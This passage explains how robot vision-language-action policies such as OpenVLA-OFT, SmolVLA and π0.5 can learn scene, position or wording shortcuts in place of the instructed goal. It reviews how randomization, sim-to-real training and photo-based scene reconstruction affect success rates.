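Ordinary tests hide the problem because a policy can often infer the task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97 percent of standard LIBERO trials with instructions and 69 percent without them. In the one group of tasks where the same scene was used for several goals, removing the instructions reduced its success to 10 percent. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result on 24 simulated household tasks. A policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.8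 percent for one trained with them.

Policies can also use words in their instructions as shortcuts. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that had learned to move down when an instruction contained the word "red", because the red object had always been at the bottom. It moved down even when the red object was at the top. A policy whose actions depend on its instruction may therefore still move toward the wrong object.

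### What randomizing the scene changes

Randomizing object positions should break the link between an object and its place. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested this in simulation by instructing a robot arm to grasp one of five objects on a table. They recorded whether the arm grasped the right object and, separately, whether it grasped anything.

In one experiment, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during testing. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 44 percent in familiar regions to zero in new ones. It still grasped something in 31 percent of the new trials but ended near the named object in only 2 percent, so in about a third of these failures it successfully grasped the wrong object. The arm may have gone to where the named object used to be, though the researchers didn't count how often this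 happened. In most of the other trials it grasped nothing, and it could have aimed badly, gripped badly or both.

Emukpere and colleagues then placed objects anywhere on the table, in both training and testing. SmolVLA succeeded in 2 percent of trials with 10,000 demonstrations and 1 percent with 100,000, while π0.5 improved from 4 to 6 percent. They mainly blame poor target selection. But SmolVLA still succeeded only 15 percent of the time when the table held a single object and there was nothing to select. In this experiment, the arm never learned to grasp reliably from random positions. Full randomization removed the shortcut but also made the task too hard for the policy to learn from these demonstrations.

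In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (March 2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues measured which kinds of randomization help a policy transfer to a physical robot. They reported more than 10,000 physical trials with OpenVLA-OFT on five two-armed tasks: clicking a bell, placing a cup, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking bowls and picking up bottles. Each policy learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. The table gives success rates averaged over the five tasks. The simulated tests used backgrounds, lighting, distractors, table heights and camera positions that the policy had not trained on.

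| Randomized in training | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Distractor objects | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Varying table height and camera position mattered most, although the software changed the height by at most 3 centimetres and the camera position by at most 1. The physical tests changed the background, lighting, objects and distractors, but not the table height or camera position, so the gain probably didn't come from practising for the exact disturbances in the tests. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the connection between what the policy sees and how it moves. A memorized movement misses when the table is 3 centimetres lower, so the policy has to use the image to guide the hand.

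Changing the background or camera position at every frame, instead of once per demonstration, raised real-world success by a further 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the task and factor. More realistic images also helped. With all five factors randomized, average real-world success was 15 percent with the crudest rendering, 30 percent with a medium setting and 38 percent with the most realistic. Accurate physics mattered less than one might expect. Success was still 30 percent when the researchers trained with almost no friction and with gravity at half a percent of its real strength.

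These gains are all in success rate, and most of them probably reflect better skill. Training length varied with the task, which suggests that each policy learned only one task and had no other to pursue instead. The distractor trials come closest to testing the policy's goal. Even after training with all five factors, success fell from 51 percent in the basic setting to 25 percent with distractors on the table. The arm may have reached for a distractor, or the clutter may have made its aim less accurate, but Jin and colleagues recorded only whether it completed the task.

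Engineers therefore can't use the ranking of factors to decide which ones to randomize against a proxy goal. For π0 with the two bags, camera position would have been the crucial factor to randomize, because it was the proxy.

### A workbench rebuilt from photographs

*GASE* (2026) describes a system that uses panoramic video to rebuild a real place for robot training. A user picks the objects the robot should handle. Software removes them from the images, fills in the background behind them and rebuilds the empty scene as a Gaussian splat. It also turns each object into a separate 3D model that can move.

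The researchers trained π0.5 on three tasks using a reconstructed tabletop, then tested it on the physical robot at the real table. They compared this with training on the same number of real demonstrations, 50 per task.

| Task | Trained in the reconstruction | Trained on real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp and move a cola can | 73% | 73% |
| Put a bottle in a box | 60% | 67% |
| Push over a paper cup | 67% | 67% |

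These percentages are consistent with 15 trials per task. If there were 15, the two kinds of training differed by one success in 45 trials. For skill, the reconstruction was a good substitute for the real table, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in so few trials.

These tests could not reveal a wrong goal, because the robot was trained and tested in the same scene and nobody swapped the cues. If the can was usually on the left, a policy that reached left would have scored as well as one that looked for the can. The three instructions would provide some evidence if a single policy had to choose among all three objects on the same table, but the paper gives too little detail about the setup to tell.

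A navigation test had the same limitation. Before training in the reconstruction, the robot never found a red fire extinguisher box that was out of sight at the start. Afterwards it found the box every time. It may have learned to look for the box or just the way to that wall. Because the system's objects can be moved, the table task could test this directly by swapping the can and the bottle, keeping the instruction the same, and recording where the arm reaches.

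### From recordings to reconstructed simulators

Engineers can correct some proxies more easily with a reconstructed scene than with a recording. The camera angle in a recording is fixed unless an image model redraws it. A reconstructed scene can produce images from any angle, so engineers could easily break the link between camera angle and task that misled π0. Breaking a link between objects requires a scene with movable objects and, if the policy learns by imitation, new demonstrations of each arrangement.

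A robot can also practise for reward in a simulator. In a separate comparison by Jin and colleagues, this practice raised average real-world success from 6 to 33 percent without randomization, and to 43 percent with it. But a robot wouldn't learn to distinguish a proxy from the goal through practice alone.

The lesson about how engineers combine data carries over better. Suppose a company scans fifty homes and trains a robot on one task in each, chosen by the homeowner. The look of each home then predicts the task, as the look of each laboratory does in Open X-Embodiment, and more accurate scans would not change this. The experiment with the third object suggests training the robot on several tasks in each home and repeating some across homes.

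The percentages probably don't apply to object-goal navigation, because many come from experiments that deliberately paired two tasks with two cues, and nearly all come from arms that imitate demonstrations. Object-goal navigation is still a close parallel, because the robot receives the name of its target as well as an image. If it only looks for the television in one scanned home and the bed in another, it can learn to ignore the name. Asking it to find the bed in the first home would show whether it ignores the name.
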